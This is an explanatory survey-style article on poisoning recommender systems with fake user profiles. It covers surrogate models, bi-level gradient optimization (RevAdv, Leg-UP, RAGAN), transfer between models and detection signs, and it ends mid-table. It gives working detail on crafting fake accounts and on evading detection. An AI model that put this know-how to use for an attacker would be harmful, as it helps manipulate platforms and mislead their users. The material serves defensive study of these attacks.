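# Poisoning recommender systems without access to the model: surrogate models and feedback from recommendation lists

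## How a recommender can be poisoned by someone who cannot see its model

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films or products, for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Most of these systems learn from the recorded behaviour of all their users, and on an open platform anyone with an account can add to that record. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker registers fake users and gives each one a history of items it has clicked, bought or rated. The aim is to change the lists that real users see once the platform has trained its recommender on a record that includes the fake users. Some papers call this a shilling attack or an injection attack.

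The attacker usually cannot inspect the target recommender, called the *victim model*. Attackers commonly train a substitute, the *surrogate model*, and design fake users that work on it, hoping they will also work on the victim. The question of *transfer* is how well they do so when the two models are of different kinds.

### From a table of clicks to a list

The standard technique is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of many. It uses a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) puts a 1 in a cell if the user has clicked, bought or visited the item, and a 0 otherwise. A 0 means the user's preference is unknown, not necessarily that they dislike the item. The paper's main dataset, venue check-ins from the service Gowalla,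 has about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, and 99.71% of the cells are 0.

The recommender's task is to put a score in each empty cell. Weighted regularized matrix factorization (WRMF), a simple model that often serves as the surrogate, does this with vectors. Every user u gets a short row of numbers p(u), every item i gets one of the same length q(i), and the predicted score is their inner product: multiply the two position by position and add up. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

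Σ w(u,i) · (x(u,i) − p(u)·q(i))² + λ · (sum of the squared lengths of all vectors)

where x(u,i) is the 0 or 1 in the table. The weight w is larger for a 1 than for a 0 (20 against 1 in a toy experiment by Tang and colleagues), because a click carries more information than a blank. The λ term keeps the vectors small. Users with similar histories end up with similar vectors. For each user the platform then ranks the items that this user has not yet touched and shows the K items with the highest scores, the top-K list.

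Platforms retrain their recommenders because people keep clicking and new items keep arriving. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) lists frequent updating among the reasons an outsider can hardly know a live system accurately. A poisoner's fake users have no effect until the platform retrains the model on their data.

### Why a few invented users change what others see

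Fake users are linked to real ones only through the item vectors, each of which has to fit its item's whole column of the table, including the fake cells. Tang and colleagues add 131 fake users to the Gowalla data, 1% of the number of real users, and their preprocessing keeps only venues with at least 15 check-ins. If all 131 fake users check in at a venue with 15 real check-ins, nearly nine in ten of its check-ins are fake, and its vector must fit them.

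The other items in a fake profile, the *filler items*, determine which way the target item's vector moves. Fake users who also clicked what thriller fans click get vectors close to those of thriller fans. Training raises the target item's score for these fake users, which also raises it for real thriller fans. But thousands of real users have a 0 in the target's column, and each 0 pulls the score down with a small weight.

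In crude attacks, all the effect comes from the fake users' clicks on the target item. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, using MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They added fake users equal in number to 5% of the real ones, and had them rate filler films chosen at random. When every fake user also rated the target film, the share of real users who had it in their top ten recommendations rose from 0.25% to 0.78%. When the fake users did not rate it by default, the share stayed at 0.25%.

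Older methods that don't learn vectors can be poisoned the same way, but more directly. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user-based recommender, which suggests to each person what others with similar taste liked, so a fake profile that copies someone's taste becomes one of those others. Early attackers filled their profiles with random or popular items. Later work treats the choice of items as an optimization problem and searches for the fake clicks that give the target the most exposure once a surrogate is retrained on them.

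### The models in the experiments

In most of this work, the victim is a published model that the researchers retrain on a public dataset. Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) is similar to WRMF in that it uses user and item vectors, but it trains on pairs of items, learning to score an item the user clicked above one the user did not. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress a row or column of the table in a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. The rebuilt values in the empty cells serve as scores. ItemAE compresses an item's column, and Mult-VAE compresses a user's row.

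Graph models treat the interaction table as a network, with users and items as nodes and interactions as the edges between them (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*). LightGCN, the usual example, computes each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors, so a fake user's clicks add edges that influence the vectors of other users and items.

Sequential models use the order of a user's clicks to predict the next one. NARM does this with a recurrent network, which reads the history one click at a time, and an attention mechanism. SASRec uses a transformer that looks only at earlier clicks, while BERT4Rec uses one that looks in both directions and learns by filling in items hidden during training. All three take a click history as input, so an outsider can conveniently query them by submitting a sequence and reading the recommendation list.

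### Aim, budget and scores

Attackers usually aim to get chosen target items into the lists of more real users, which is called a *promotion attack*. Demoting items gets less attention, partly because an attacker can demote an item by promoting others, as Huang and colleagues point out. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds a third aim, making recommendations worse across the whole service, which would suit a rival platform more than a seller.

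Researchers cap the number of fake users, most often at 1% of the number of real users. On MovieLens-1M, which has about 6,000 users, that is about 60 accounts. Mao and colleagues calculate that it would be 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, which is a reason to doubt that a 1% cap keeps the attack small. Researchers also cap the length of each fake profile so that it does not stand out. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets this cap at the average profile length of real users, which is 38 items on MovieLens-1M.

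The main score is the hit ratio, HR@K, which is the share of real users whose top K recommendations contain the target. Suppose a shop recommends ten items to each of its 1,000 real users, and a certain kettle appears in 4 of the 1,000 lists, so HR@10 is 0.004. After the shop retrains with ten fake users in its data, the kettle appears in 12 lists, and HR@10 is 0.012. The hit ratio has tripled, which means eight more people see the kettle. When a paper reports a relative increase, the absolute increase is also worth checking. Huang and colleagues report that on music data from Last.fm, their attack got unpopular items recommended to about 52.6 times more users; the hit ratio went from 0.03% to 1.61%, with a budget of 5%.

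A hit ratio after an attack is hard to interpret without the *clean baseline*, the same measurement on the same model trained without fake users. Baselines differ a lot between models. Xie and colleagues drew five target films at random from MovieLens-1M and found that, before any attack, HR@20 was 6.1% on WRMF and 1.5% on SimGCL, a graph model.

Studies also differ in how they count hits. Xie and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, record a hit if any one of five targets appears in the list, whereas Huang and colleagues score each target separately and average the results, which gives lower numbers. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, rank an item against only 100 randomly drawn others. Random ordering would give an HR@10 of about 10% on that test, but 0.3% if all 3,416 films in their MovieLens data were ranked.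 Hit ratios from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and it is safer to compare attacks within one paper.

NDCG@K (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives more weight to higher positions in the list. With a single target, each user contributes 1/log₂(r + 1) if the target is at rank r within the top K, and 0 otherwise. The contribution is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth.

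Agreement@K measures how closely a surrogate imitates the victim. It is the number of items that appear in both models' top-K lists, divided by K. If the two top-10 lists share seven items, agreement@10 is 0.7, whatever their order. The measure matters most for *model extraction*, in which the attacker trains a surrogate to reproduce the victim's lists, as Yue and colleagues did with lists of 100 items.

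### Poisoning is not profile pollution

Poisoning and *profile pollution* often appear together, and Yue and colleagues carry out both. Poisoning adds fake users, whose data changes the model when it is retrained. Profile pollution adds items to a real user's history, which changes that person's recommendations without changing the model. It needs access to the victim's account or browser. Huang and colleagues describe the older method, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send actions to a site where the visitor is logged in. Earlier researchers showed that this works on YouTube, Amazon and Google, though it is hard to carry out at scale. Yue and colleagues instead assume that the attacker uses malware.

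Pollution affects each user far more than poisoning does. For popular target films on MovieLens-1M, with NARM as the victim model, Yue and colleagues raised the target's NDCG@10 from 0.202 to 0.987 by appending ten items to each user's history, while poisoning with 60 fake users raised it to 0.205. The comparison is loose because the poisoning runs promoted groups of items and the pollution runs promoted single items, but pollution results are not evidence of what fake accounts can do.

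### What an outsider can still find out

An attacker who cannot see the model can use three sources of information. One is public interaction data. Tang and colleagues cite ratings and reviews on Amazon, follower lists on Twitter and upvotes on Quora, while Mao and colleagues cite the partial datasets from Amazon and Steam that are free to download. The attacker can train a surrogate model on this data without contacting the platform until the fake users register.

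Whether an attacker could realistically have the full table depends on the kind of data. The public examples are mostly things people do in the open, such as rating or following. The experiments mostly turn these into 0s and 1s to imitate clicks and purchases, which platforms rely on more and do not publish. Yue and colleagues write that an attacker would find training data on clicks and views very difficult to obtain. An attack that assumes the full table is therefore better read as a worst case, which is how Tang and colleagues present it.

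The second source is the lists that the victim returns to queries, where a *query* is one request that returns one list. A list ranks items without giving their scores, so it contains less information than the surrogate's output. But it comes from the victim itself, and an attacker's account can collect lists as ordinary users do, by clicking on items and reading what appears next.

The third source is a change in those lists after an attack. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, set up "pretend users" on the target platform before the attack begins. After injecting fake profiles, they read the pretend users' lists and score the attempt by the share that contains the target item. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, use the name *spy users* for such accounts,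 which exist only so that the attacker can read their recommendations.

The attacker can learn from this feedback whether a particular fake profile worked, which cannot be learned from ordinary queries. It is also harder to get, because each attempt uses up fake accounts and the feedback arrives only after the victim recommender has incorporated them. Chen and colleagues assume that it arrives immediately, which would not be true of a platform that retrains every night, for example.

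### "Black-box" and "gray-box"

Security researchers classify attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker knows everything, something, or little to nothing. Recommender researchers use the last two terms inconsistently. Tang and colleagues use black-box for their transfer tests, in which the attacker has the training data but does not know the model. Xie and colleagues give their attacker the same knowledge but call the setting gray-box, though they also refer to a "black-box victim model". Huang and colleagues use gray-box for an attacker who knows both the training data and the algorithm, and whose surrogate differs from the victim only in the number of neural-network layers.

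Sources may disagree about whether a black-box attacker has access to the training data. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a black-box attack that manipulates a recommender's interaction data without access to its algorithm, which leaves the question open. For Chen and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot easily get the training data either.

| Work | Its label | Training data held | Knowledge of the model | Use of the victim's lists |
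|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | black-box | all | none | none |
| Xie and colleagues | gray-box | all | none | none |
| Huang and colleagues, transfer test | gray-box | all | algorithm, but not the number of layers | none |
| Mao and colleagues | black-box | part | none | none |
| Yue and colleagues | black-box | none | type of model in the main tests, no weights | top-100 lists |
| Fan and colleagues | black-box | none, but real profiles from a similar platform | none | lists of pretend users |
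| Chen and colleagues | black-box | none, but public facts about the items | none | lists of spy users |

"Black-box" thus covers both attackers who have all the training data and attackers who have none. Two experiments can be compared if their descriptions include how much of the interaction data the attacker has, what the attacker knows about the model, and which recommendation lists the attacker can see.

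## Tang, Wen and Wang (2020): fake users designed on one model and tested on others

In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the attacker holds the full interaction table, and so can train a surrogate, add fake users, retrain and check the result as often as necessary. The difficulty is finding the best fake users. Tang and colleagues argue that most earlier attacks searched for them inexactly and so did less damage than they could have. They also object that earlier researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the target, which left it unclear what a more realistic attacker could achieve. Later papers call the method RevAdv. Xie and colleagues reran it as a baseline in 2026, with a WRMF surrogate on MovieLens-1M and Gowalla.

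### One optimization inside another

Let X be the table of real users' clicks, and F the table of fake users' clicks, with one row per fake user and the same columns as X. Let θ stand for everything the surrogate learns, which in WRMF means all the user vectors and item vectors. The attacker's problem is then:

choose F to minimise L_attack(θ*(F)),

where θ*(F) is the θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(F, θ)

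The lower line is ordinary training. L_train is the surrogate's usual loss, such as the WRMF formula given earlier, and it treats real and fake rows alike because the platform cannot tell them apart. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the fake data F. L_attack is high when the target items rank low for real users after training. The attacker can change F but not θ, so they have to train the surrogate with each candidate F to find out how good it is. This is a bi-level problem, with training as the inner level and the choice of fake data as the outer one.

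F must also keep to the caps on fake users and profile length, and its cells must be 0 or 1. There are too many possibilities to try them all. Xie and colleagues say the number of candidates grows like the number of items raised to the power of the total number of fake clicks. With their cap of 33 venues per fake user on Gowalla, that is 14,007 to the power of 4,323, a number with nearly 18,000 digits.

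The alternative is to follow a gradient, which requires a loss that changes smoothly. The hit ratio does not, since a small rise in a target's score usually leaves it outside the same lists as before. RevAdv uses a cross-entropy loss instead:

L_attack = − Σ over targets t, Σ over real users u, log( exp(r(u,t)) / Σ over all items i of exp(r(u,i)) )

Here r(u,i) is the score the trained model gives item i for user u. The fraction inside the logarithm turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In a catalogue of three items where the target scores 0 and the others score 2 and 1, the target's share is 0.09 and the user adds 2.41 to the loss. If the target's score rises to 2, its share becomes 0.42 and the user adds 0.86.

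Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, use a different stand-in for the hit ratio. For each user, they compare the target only with the N items currently in that user's list, and pass each difference in score through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A user who has the target very far down the ranking falls on the flat part of the curve and so has little effect on the search. Under cross-entropy, such a user has about as much effect as any user can, although users who have the target just outside their list would be much easier to win over. A later attack called DADA, which Xie and colleagues also run, changes the loss to give more weight to users who are easy to manipulate.

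### The search, round by round

The method starts from an initial set of fake clicks and repeats the same round many times:

1. Train the surrogate on X and F together for a fixed number of steps.
2. Compute L_attack from the scores that the trained surrogate gives to real users.
3. Compute the gradient of L_attack with respect to F, which tells the attacker, for every cell of the fake table, whether a slightly larger value would help the targets or hurt them.
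4. Move each cell a little in the helpful direction.
5. Turn the result back into permissible profiles of 0s and 1s.

After the last round, the rows of F are the accounts to register.

The gradient in the third step only makes sense if a cell can take values between 0 and 1. A real user either clicks on a venue or doesn't, but the WRMF loss can also be computed with fractions, so the search can use them and the attacker rounds them later. Xie and colleagues keep the N items with the highest values for each fake user and drop the rest. Fang and colleagues, who work with star ratings, let the ratings vary continuously, add a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, and convert them to whole numbers at the end. Either way, the platform trains on profiles slightly different from those the search produced, which can cancel some of the gain from a more exact gradient.

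### What earlier attacks left out of the gradient

The third step is where Tang and colleagues part company with their predecessors. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum:

dL_attack/dF = ∂L_attack/∂F + (∂L_attack/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂F)

The term ∂L_attack/∂F is the direct effect of the fake data F on the attack loss, with the trained parameters θ* held fixed. The product after it is the retraining effect, which arises because changing F changes θ*. In WRMF, a real user's score is p(u)·q(i), which contains no fake clicks, so the direct effect is zero. According to the paper, most earlier attacks ignored how θ* depends on F.

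Is that fair? The 2016 attack of Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, is a good test, because its published formulas do send the gradient through the trained parameters. They use the fact that, at the end of training, each vector satisfies an equation in terms of the others. In the notation used here, an item's vector satisfies

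λ · q(i) = Σ over users u who rated i of (rating(u,i) − p(u)·q(i)) · p(u)

where the sum includes the fake users. If a fake rating changes, this equation gives the resulting change in q(i), provided that the user vectors hold still. Li and colleagues make that assumption for real users and set the change in their vectors to zero. In reality those vectors move as well. When a film's vector shifts, the next round of training shifts everyone who rated it, then the other films they rated, and so on outwards. So the 2016 attack counts the first ripple and drops the later ones. "Ignored" is too strong for it, although the gradient is certainly incomplete.

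A larger restriction in that attack, unrelated to the chain rule, is that Li and colleagues randomly pick the items that each fake user rates and optimize only the ratings. That would leave almost nothing to optimize in a table of 0s and 1s, where every click has the same value. RevAdv instead searches over the choice of filler items.

Fang and colleagues are harder to classify. They do calculate how trained parameters respond to a change in the data, using a statistical tool called an influence function. To estimate how a predicted rating would change if one rating were removed from the training data, they multiply the gradient of the predicted rating, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the gradient of the removed rating's loss. The inverse matrix accounts for how all the parameters respond together, so the estimate includes indirect effects, at least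 for small changes. But they use this estimate to choose a subset of influential real users, whose recommendations the attack then tries to change, and they set the fake ratings with a separate gradient method. They also build fake users one at a time and don't revise earlier ones after adding later ones.

The resulting attack still worked. On ratings from Yelp, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the real ones put a randomly selected target into the top-N lists of 150 times more users. An incomplete gradient can evidently point in a useful direction, so the question is how much a complete gradient improves the attack.

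The objection does not apply to attacks on recommenders that have no parameters to train. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) attack a user-based recommender, which bases its recommendations on each user's nearest neighbours. The similarity between a real user and a fake one is a direct function of the fake profile, so the gradient consists only of the direct effect. UNAttack, their method, aims to place fake users in the neighbourhoods of as many real users as possible and to move the target item up those users' lists.

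### Unrolling the training

RevAdv gets at the retraining effect by treating the training run as one long calculation and differentiating through it, which researchers call *unrolling*. Suppose each training step moves the parameters against the gradient g of the training loss, with step size α:

θ(s) = θ(s−1) − α · g(θ(s−1), F)

Write D(s) for the derivative of θ(s) with respect to the fake data. Differentiating both sides gives

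D(s) = (I − α·H) · D(s−1) − α · M

where I is the identity matrix, H holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to θ, and M says how g itself changes with F. Fake data thus influences the parameters at every step, through M, and part of that influence carries over into the next step, through D(s−1). The software never has to build D, which would be enormous. It runs backwards from the attack loss through the last training step, then the one before, and so on to the start.

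The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them is the main burden. Gowalla has about 27,300 users and items once the fake users are added. If each has a vector of 64 numbers, a common length, one copy of the parameters takes about 7 megabytes, and a hundred training steps take 0.7 gigabytes before counting any intermediate results. For a platform with a million users and a million items, a hundred steps would take about 51 gigabytes. The attack also takes time, because each change to the fake data requires another training run and another backward pass through it.

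Unrolling only the last few training steps, and treating everything before them as fixed, saves computation but can send the attacker's search in the wrong direction. For example, training might pull a model's two parameters towards a value the attacker controls, with one covering 10% of the remaining distance at each step and the other 1%. After 100 steps, increasing the attacker's value by 1 unit moves the fast parameter by 1 unit and the slow one by 0.63. An attacker who unrolls only the last five steps would calculate 0.41 and 0.05. A larger step size in the search could make up for both numbers being too small, but it would not correct their ratio, which is about eight instead of about 1.6. A real surrogate has many parameters that learn at different speeds, so the same error can arise there.

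Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a toy dataset with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. It reached an HR@10 of 0.368 when they unrolled only 5% of the training steps and 0.568 when they unrolled all of them. These rates correspond to about 331 and 511 of the 900 real users.

This is a large gain for the same number of fake accounts, and it supports the claim that approximate attacks understate the danger. But the toy numbers are not a forecast for a real platform, because one account in ten is fake and, with only 300 items, a target would appear in 3.3% of top-ten lists by chance. The shortcut still reached about two thirds of the full computation's hit ratio, so an attacker short of memory could still do damage. The test also measures only how well the attacker solves the surrogate's problem. A better solution to that problem may not work better against another model, since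 the two-level formula does not include the victim model.

### Who had tested transfer before

The complaint that earlier work assumed perfect knowledge applies to Li and colleagues, but they made that assumption on purpose. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system, and describe the result as a worst-case analysis.

Others had already gone further. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), an earlier attack by Fang's group, used three levels of attacker knowledge. In one, the attacker knew the graph-based algorithm and its only parameter, the restart probability. In another, the attacker knew only the algorithm. In the hardest, the attacker designed fake users for the graph-based recommender while the target used matrix factorization, and the attack still worked. Chen, Xu and colleagues report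 that UNAttack's fake users, designed for a neighbourhood method, also worked against BPR matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering. The later attack by Fang and colleagues still worked when the attacker did not know the recommender's parameters.

Earlier papers had already tested fake users on models other than the one that produced them, but Tang and colleagues' experiment is broader. The earlier tests used one surrogate, usually the model that the attack was aimed at, and added one or two other victims as a check. Tang and colleagues design fake users on several surrogates and test them all on the same victims with the same data. A study of transfer needs this comparison because the choice of surrogate is the only decision about the model that the attacker fully controls.

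### The test on Gowalla

The attacker injects 131 fake users to promote five target venues. The score is HR@50, the share of users who have at least one of the five in their top 50 recommendations. This measure is generous, because a recommender that ordered the 14,000 venues at random would score about 1.8%, which is 25 times the random rate for a single target in a top ten.

The six victim models are all collaborative filters, but they compute scores from the table in quite different ways. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF), collaborative metric learning (CML) and item-based collaborative filtering (ItemCF) appear here for the first time.

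| Victim | How it scores an item for a user | How a fake profile can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| WRMF | inner product of a user vector and an item vector | moves the vectors of the items it contains |
| ItemAE | compresses and rebuilds the item's column | makes the target's column resemble those of its filler items |
| NCF | passes user and item vectors through a neural network | moves the vectors and the network's weights |
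| Mult-VAE | compresses and rebuilds the user's row | adds a training example in which filler items and target go together |
| CML | distance between a user and an item in a learned space | pulls the target towards the filler items |
| ItemCF | similarity to items the user already has, counted from shared users | raises the count of users that the target and the filler items share |

The last column suggests why fake users designed on one of these models might also work on another. In each case the filler items have the effect described earlier for WRMF, and any model that learns from which items occur together will be affected to some extent. Tang and colleagues state more generally that the attacker's model may differ from the target model but must have similar properties for the attack to transfer.

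ItemCF often measures how similar two venues are by cosine similarity, which is the number of users they share divided by the square root of the product of their check-in totals. If a target venue has 15 real check-ins, a filler venue has 100, and no real user has been to both, their similarity is 0. If all 131 fake users then check in at both, it rises to 131 / √(146 × 231), or 0.71, and the target will probably be among the closest matches for everyone who has been to the filler venue.

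The paper compares its attack with a baseline in which the fake users choose their fillers at random. Each fake user has 33 check-ins, five of them at the targets, which leaves 28 for fillers. Spread over 14,000 venues, these put an average of 0.26 fake users at any given filler venue, and its similarity to the target is about 0.002. The baseline has as many fake accounts and fake clicks as the optimized attack, but its clicks hardly connect the target to the filler venues.

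The same sum shows the trade-off in allocating the fake users' 3,668 filler clicks. Concentrating them on a few venues ties the target tightly to the fans of those venues only, while spreading them reaches more people with a weaker link. The best compromise depends on how a model converts shared clicks into scores. ItemCF counts them directly, whereas WRMF compresses them into short vectors, so that a link to one venue also draws the target closer to similar venues no fake user has visited. A profile tuned to a model like WRMF can therefore waste clicks on one like ItemCF. Fake users probably do better on victims that resemble the surrogate, and the paper's abstract lists limits to transfer among its findings.

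The experiment is better evidence that the attack transfers between models than of how much of its effect survives, because the paper shows the comparison between surrogates, including the random baseline, as a bar chart and not as a table of hit ratios. The comparison also uses a single dataset, and every victim trains on the same table that the attacker used to design the fake users. An outsider with last month's data, or only half of the data, would lose more of the effect, and the test does not measure that loss. The six victims don't include a graph model or a sequential one, so a platform that runs something like LightGCN or SASRec would learn little from these results about its own exposure.

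### What gives the fake users away

Apart from the limit on clicks, nothing in the two-level problem pushes fake users to resemble real ones, so the search can choose any combination of venues that lowers the attack loss. Tang and colleagues found signs that could identify the generated users, and they offer these findings as a starting point for defences.

One such sign is that, if each fake user checks in at all five targets, 131 accounts share a combination of venues that probably no real account has. The targets are random venues, and the average Gowalla user has been to 33 out of 14,000. If visits were independent, the chance that a given person had been to all five would be below one in a trillion. Real visits cluster by city and taste, which raises the odds, but there is no particular reason for randomly drawn venues to cluster together. A defender can also spot a sudden jump in a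 little-visited venue's check-ins without machine learning.

Li and colleagues had already used a random sampling method to generate fake users whose behaviour stays close to that of normal users, though this sacrifices some of the attacker's objective. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate fake users from real ones. It was effective against older attacks, including Li and colleagues', but missed a large fraction of the fake users from Fang and colleagues' own attack. Optimized profiles are therefore not always conspicuous, though a classifier trained on one attack's fake users is a weaker defender than a platform that can also see when and from where accounts were opened.

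An attacker using RevAdv could hide the shared combination by giving each account only one of the five targets. Each target would then get about 26 fake check-ins instead of 131.

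## Huang and colleagues, RAPU and Leg-UP: how closely the surrogate must match the victim

A surrogate can differ from the victim in the type of model or in its training data, which may be incomplete or partly false. The Gowalla test changed only the model. In experiments published between 2021 and 2025, missing data usually weakened the attack only slightly, though most of the missing-data tests were mild. The choice of surrogate model sometimes determined whether the attack worked at all.

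### A victim with more or fewer layers

Huang and colleagues attacked NeuMF, a deep-learning recommender from 2017 with two parallel halves. One half takes the inner product of a user vector and an item vector, as WRMF does. The other passes a separate pair of user and item vectors through a stack of neural-network layers. A final layer combines the two results into a score for the item.

Their method avoids computing a gradient through the whole training run, which takes a lot of computation. They train a surrogate normally, then continue training it with an extra loss term that is low when the target item gets into real users' recommendation lists. The result roughly approximates a poisoned recommender. They use it to score items for a new fake user and take the 30 highest-scoring ones as fillers. The attack builds fake users one at a time, and each time it picks an item, it lowers that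 item's chance of being picked again so that the fake users don't all click on the same films.

For the transfer test, Huang and colleagues kept the same fake users and changed the number of layers in the victim, but they do not give the two layer counts. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-100K, HR@10 for randomly chosen target films was 1.51% when surrogate and victim matched and 1.50% when they did not. For target films with fewer than six ratings, HR@10 fell from 2.06% to 1.41%, still about four times the result of the best older attack on the changed victim.

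According to the paper, the attack on the Last.fm music data increased the hit ratio for random targets by about 22.8 times on the changed victim, against 9.1 times on the matching one. The increase was larger only because the changed victim had a lower clean baseline, 0.09% against 0.24%. Its hit ratio after the attack was also lower, 2.14% against 2.43%, or about 15 of the 701 real users instead of 17.

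The attack did worse with few fake users. At 1%, which is seven accounts on Last.fm, it reached 0.22% for random targets on the changed victim, while fake users with randomly chosen fillers reached 0.24%. On the matching victim, the optimized attack had been clearly ahead, at 0.68% against 0.48%. It lost that advantage on the changed victim, but it was probably no worse than the random attack, because the gap is a fraction of one listener.

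Changing the layer count is a weak test of transfer, because both models learn a vector for every user and item, contain the same inner-product half, and train on the same table with the same loss. An attacker who knows that a platform runs NeuMF, but not how many layers it has, already knows most of what they need to build a close surrogate. The test does show that an attacker needn't guess every setting correctly, which is useful but a much weaker claim than transfer to an unknown recommender.

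Huang and colleagues also tested a baseline with a bigger mismatch between surrogate and victim, running Li and colleagues' matrix-factorization attack against NeuMF. On MovieLens-1M with 5% fake users, it reached 0.60%, below the 0.69% that random fillers achieved. The experiment turned every rating into a 1, which probably disabled an attack that optimizes only ratings, so the low score may not reflect a failure to transfer.

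### Swapping the surrogate

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, replacing the surrogate with a different kind of model. Their attack, Leg-UP, uses a neural network to generate the fake profiles.

The network, called the generator, starts from the ratings of randomly chosen real users. It compresses and rebuilds each set of ratings, then converts the results into one to five stars. It learns the cutoffs between stars separately for each fake user, so the same preference can become four stars from a picky user and five from a generous one. To train the generator, Lin and colleagues add its profiles to the real data, train a surrogate on the mixture, and use RevAdv's cross-entropy loss to measure how high the target ranks. They unroll only the surrogate's last training step. A second network,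 the discriminator, learns to tell fake profiles from real ones, and the generator is penalized when the discriminator succeeds.

The disguise can be expensive. On MovieLens-100K, with NeuMF as the victim, HR@10 was 18% with the discriminator and 56% without it.

Lin and colleagues injected 50 fake users into each of seven datasets and tested six victims, all of which predicted star ratings. IAutoRec is an autoencoder that reconstructs an item's column of the rating matrix, and UAutoRec does the same for a user's row. SVD and NMF are forms of matrix factorization, Slope One predicts a rating from the average difference between the ratings of two items, and NeuMF was adapted to predict star ratings. Leg-UP had the highest hit ratio in 30 of the 42 combinations of dataset and victim. RevAdv, which also used a WRMF surrogate, came first in two. The segment attack, an old method that pairs the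 target with a few well-liked items and uses no surrogate, came first in eight.

How well a victim resisted the attack depended heavily on the dataset. With WRMF as the surrogate, Leg-UP put the target in the lists of 1.5% of users when IAutoRec was the victim on MovieLens-100K, the lowest figure of the six victims. On Amazon's car-products data, the figure for IAutoRec was 99.6%, the highest of the six. The average film in MovieLens-100K has 59 ratings and the average car product has 11, so 50 fake ratings have far more influence on a car product. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for Slope One fell from 58% on MovieLens-100K to 11% on the car products.

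Lin and colleagues then replaced WRMF with IAutoRec or with SVD++, an extension of SVD that also uses which items a user rated, whatever the rating. They ran these tests on two Amazon datasets, one for tools and one for groceries. The table gives HR@10 in percent.

| Data | Surrogate | IAutoRec | UAutoRec | SVD | NMF | NeuMF | Slope One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | IAutoRec | 70.8 | 0.4 | 71.7 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
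| Tools | SVD++ | 93.5 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 41.6 |
| Groceries | IAutoRec | 86.6 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 76.5 |
| Groceries | SVD++ | 86.9 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 82.6 |

They conclude that changing the surrogate usually does not affect performance much. That fairly describes the SVD and NMF results. On the tools data, however, the same change took the attack on UAutoRec from having almost no effect to placing the target item in every user's list, and it nearly doubled the hit ratio on Slope One.

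A surrogate of the same kind as the victim was also not the best choice. Against IAutoRec, fake users designed on SVD++ did better than those designed on IAutoRec in all twelve comparisons. A surrogate has to give the search useful gradients as well as resemble the victim, and SVD++ may have been easier to optimize against.

The steady results on SVD are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. RevAdv scored between 70.5% and 74.1% on SVD with every surrogate in the same tests, although it did far worse than Leg-UP on most other victims. A model that predicts star ratings learns each item's average rating. If an obscure product suddenly gets 50 five-star ratings from fake users, its predicted rating rises for nearly everyone, whatever else those users rated. The choice of surrogate mainly affects the fillers, which seem to matter little against SVD.

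The default WRMF surrogate is harder to compare, because Lin and colleagues show its results on the tools and groceries data only as shades in a heatmap. They give figures for a separate set of runs, which varied the number of fake users, but do not name the victim. It was probably NeuMF, because the figures for three other datasets match the published NeuMF results to four decimal places. With the default budget, these runs give 54.9% on tools and 85.6% on groceries. If the victim was NeuMF, WRMF beat both alternatives by a factor of at least 30 on tools and more than 100 on groceries, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the surrogate matters little. But the two sets of runs may have differed in some setting that the paper does not mention.

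Either way, the comparison covers two datasets, and neither the surrogates nor the victims include a graph model.

### Some victims resist every attack

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* presents a later attack called RAGAN, whose fake users leave written reviews as well as star ratings. A generator modelled on Leg-UP's produces the ratings, starting from real users who have bought items similar to the target. For each rating, the attack finds real reviews that gave similar-looking products the same number of stars. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model, then uses them to write a new review in a randomly chosen style. The surrogate, DeepCoNN++, is a recommender that takes review text as input.

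The paper compares RAGAN with ten other attacks, including Leg-UP and the attack of Huang and colleagues, each with 3% fake users. The table gives HR@10 in percent for four of the attacks on two of the three datasets. The victim models use only ratings.

| Attack | Instruments, WRMF | Instruments, NCF | Instruments, LightGCN | Yelp, WRMF | Yelp, NCF | Yelp, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
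| Random fillers | 26.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 43.8 | 25.3 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
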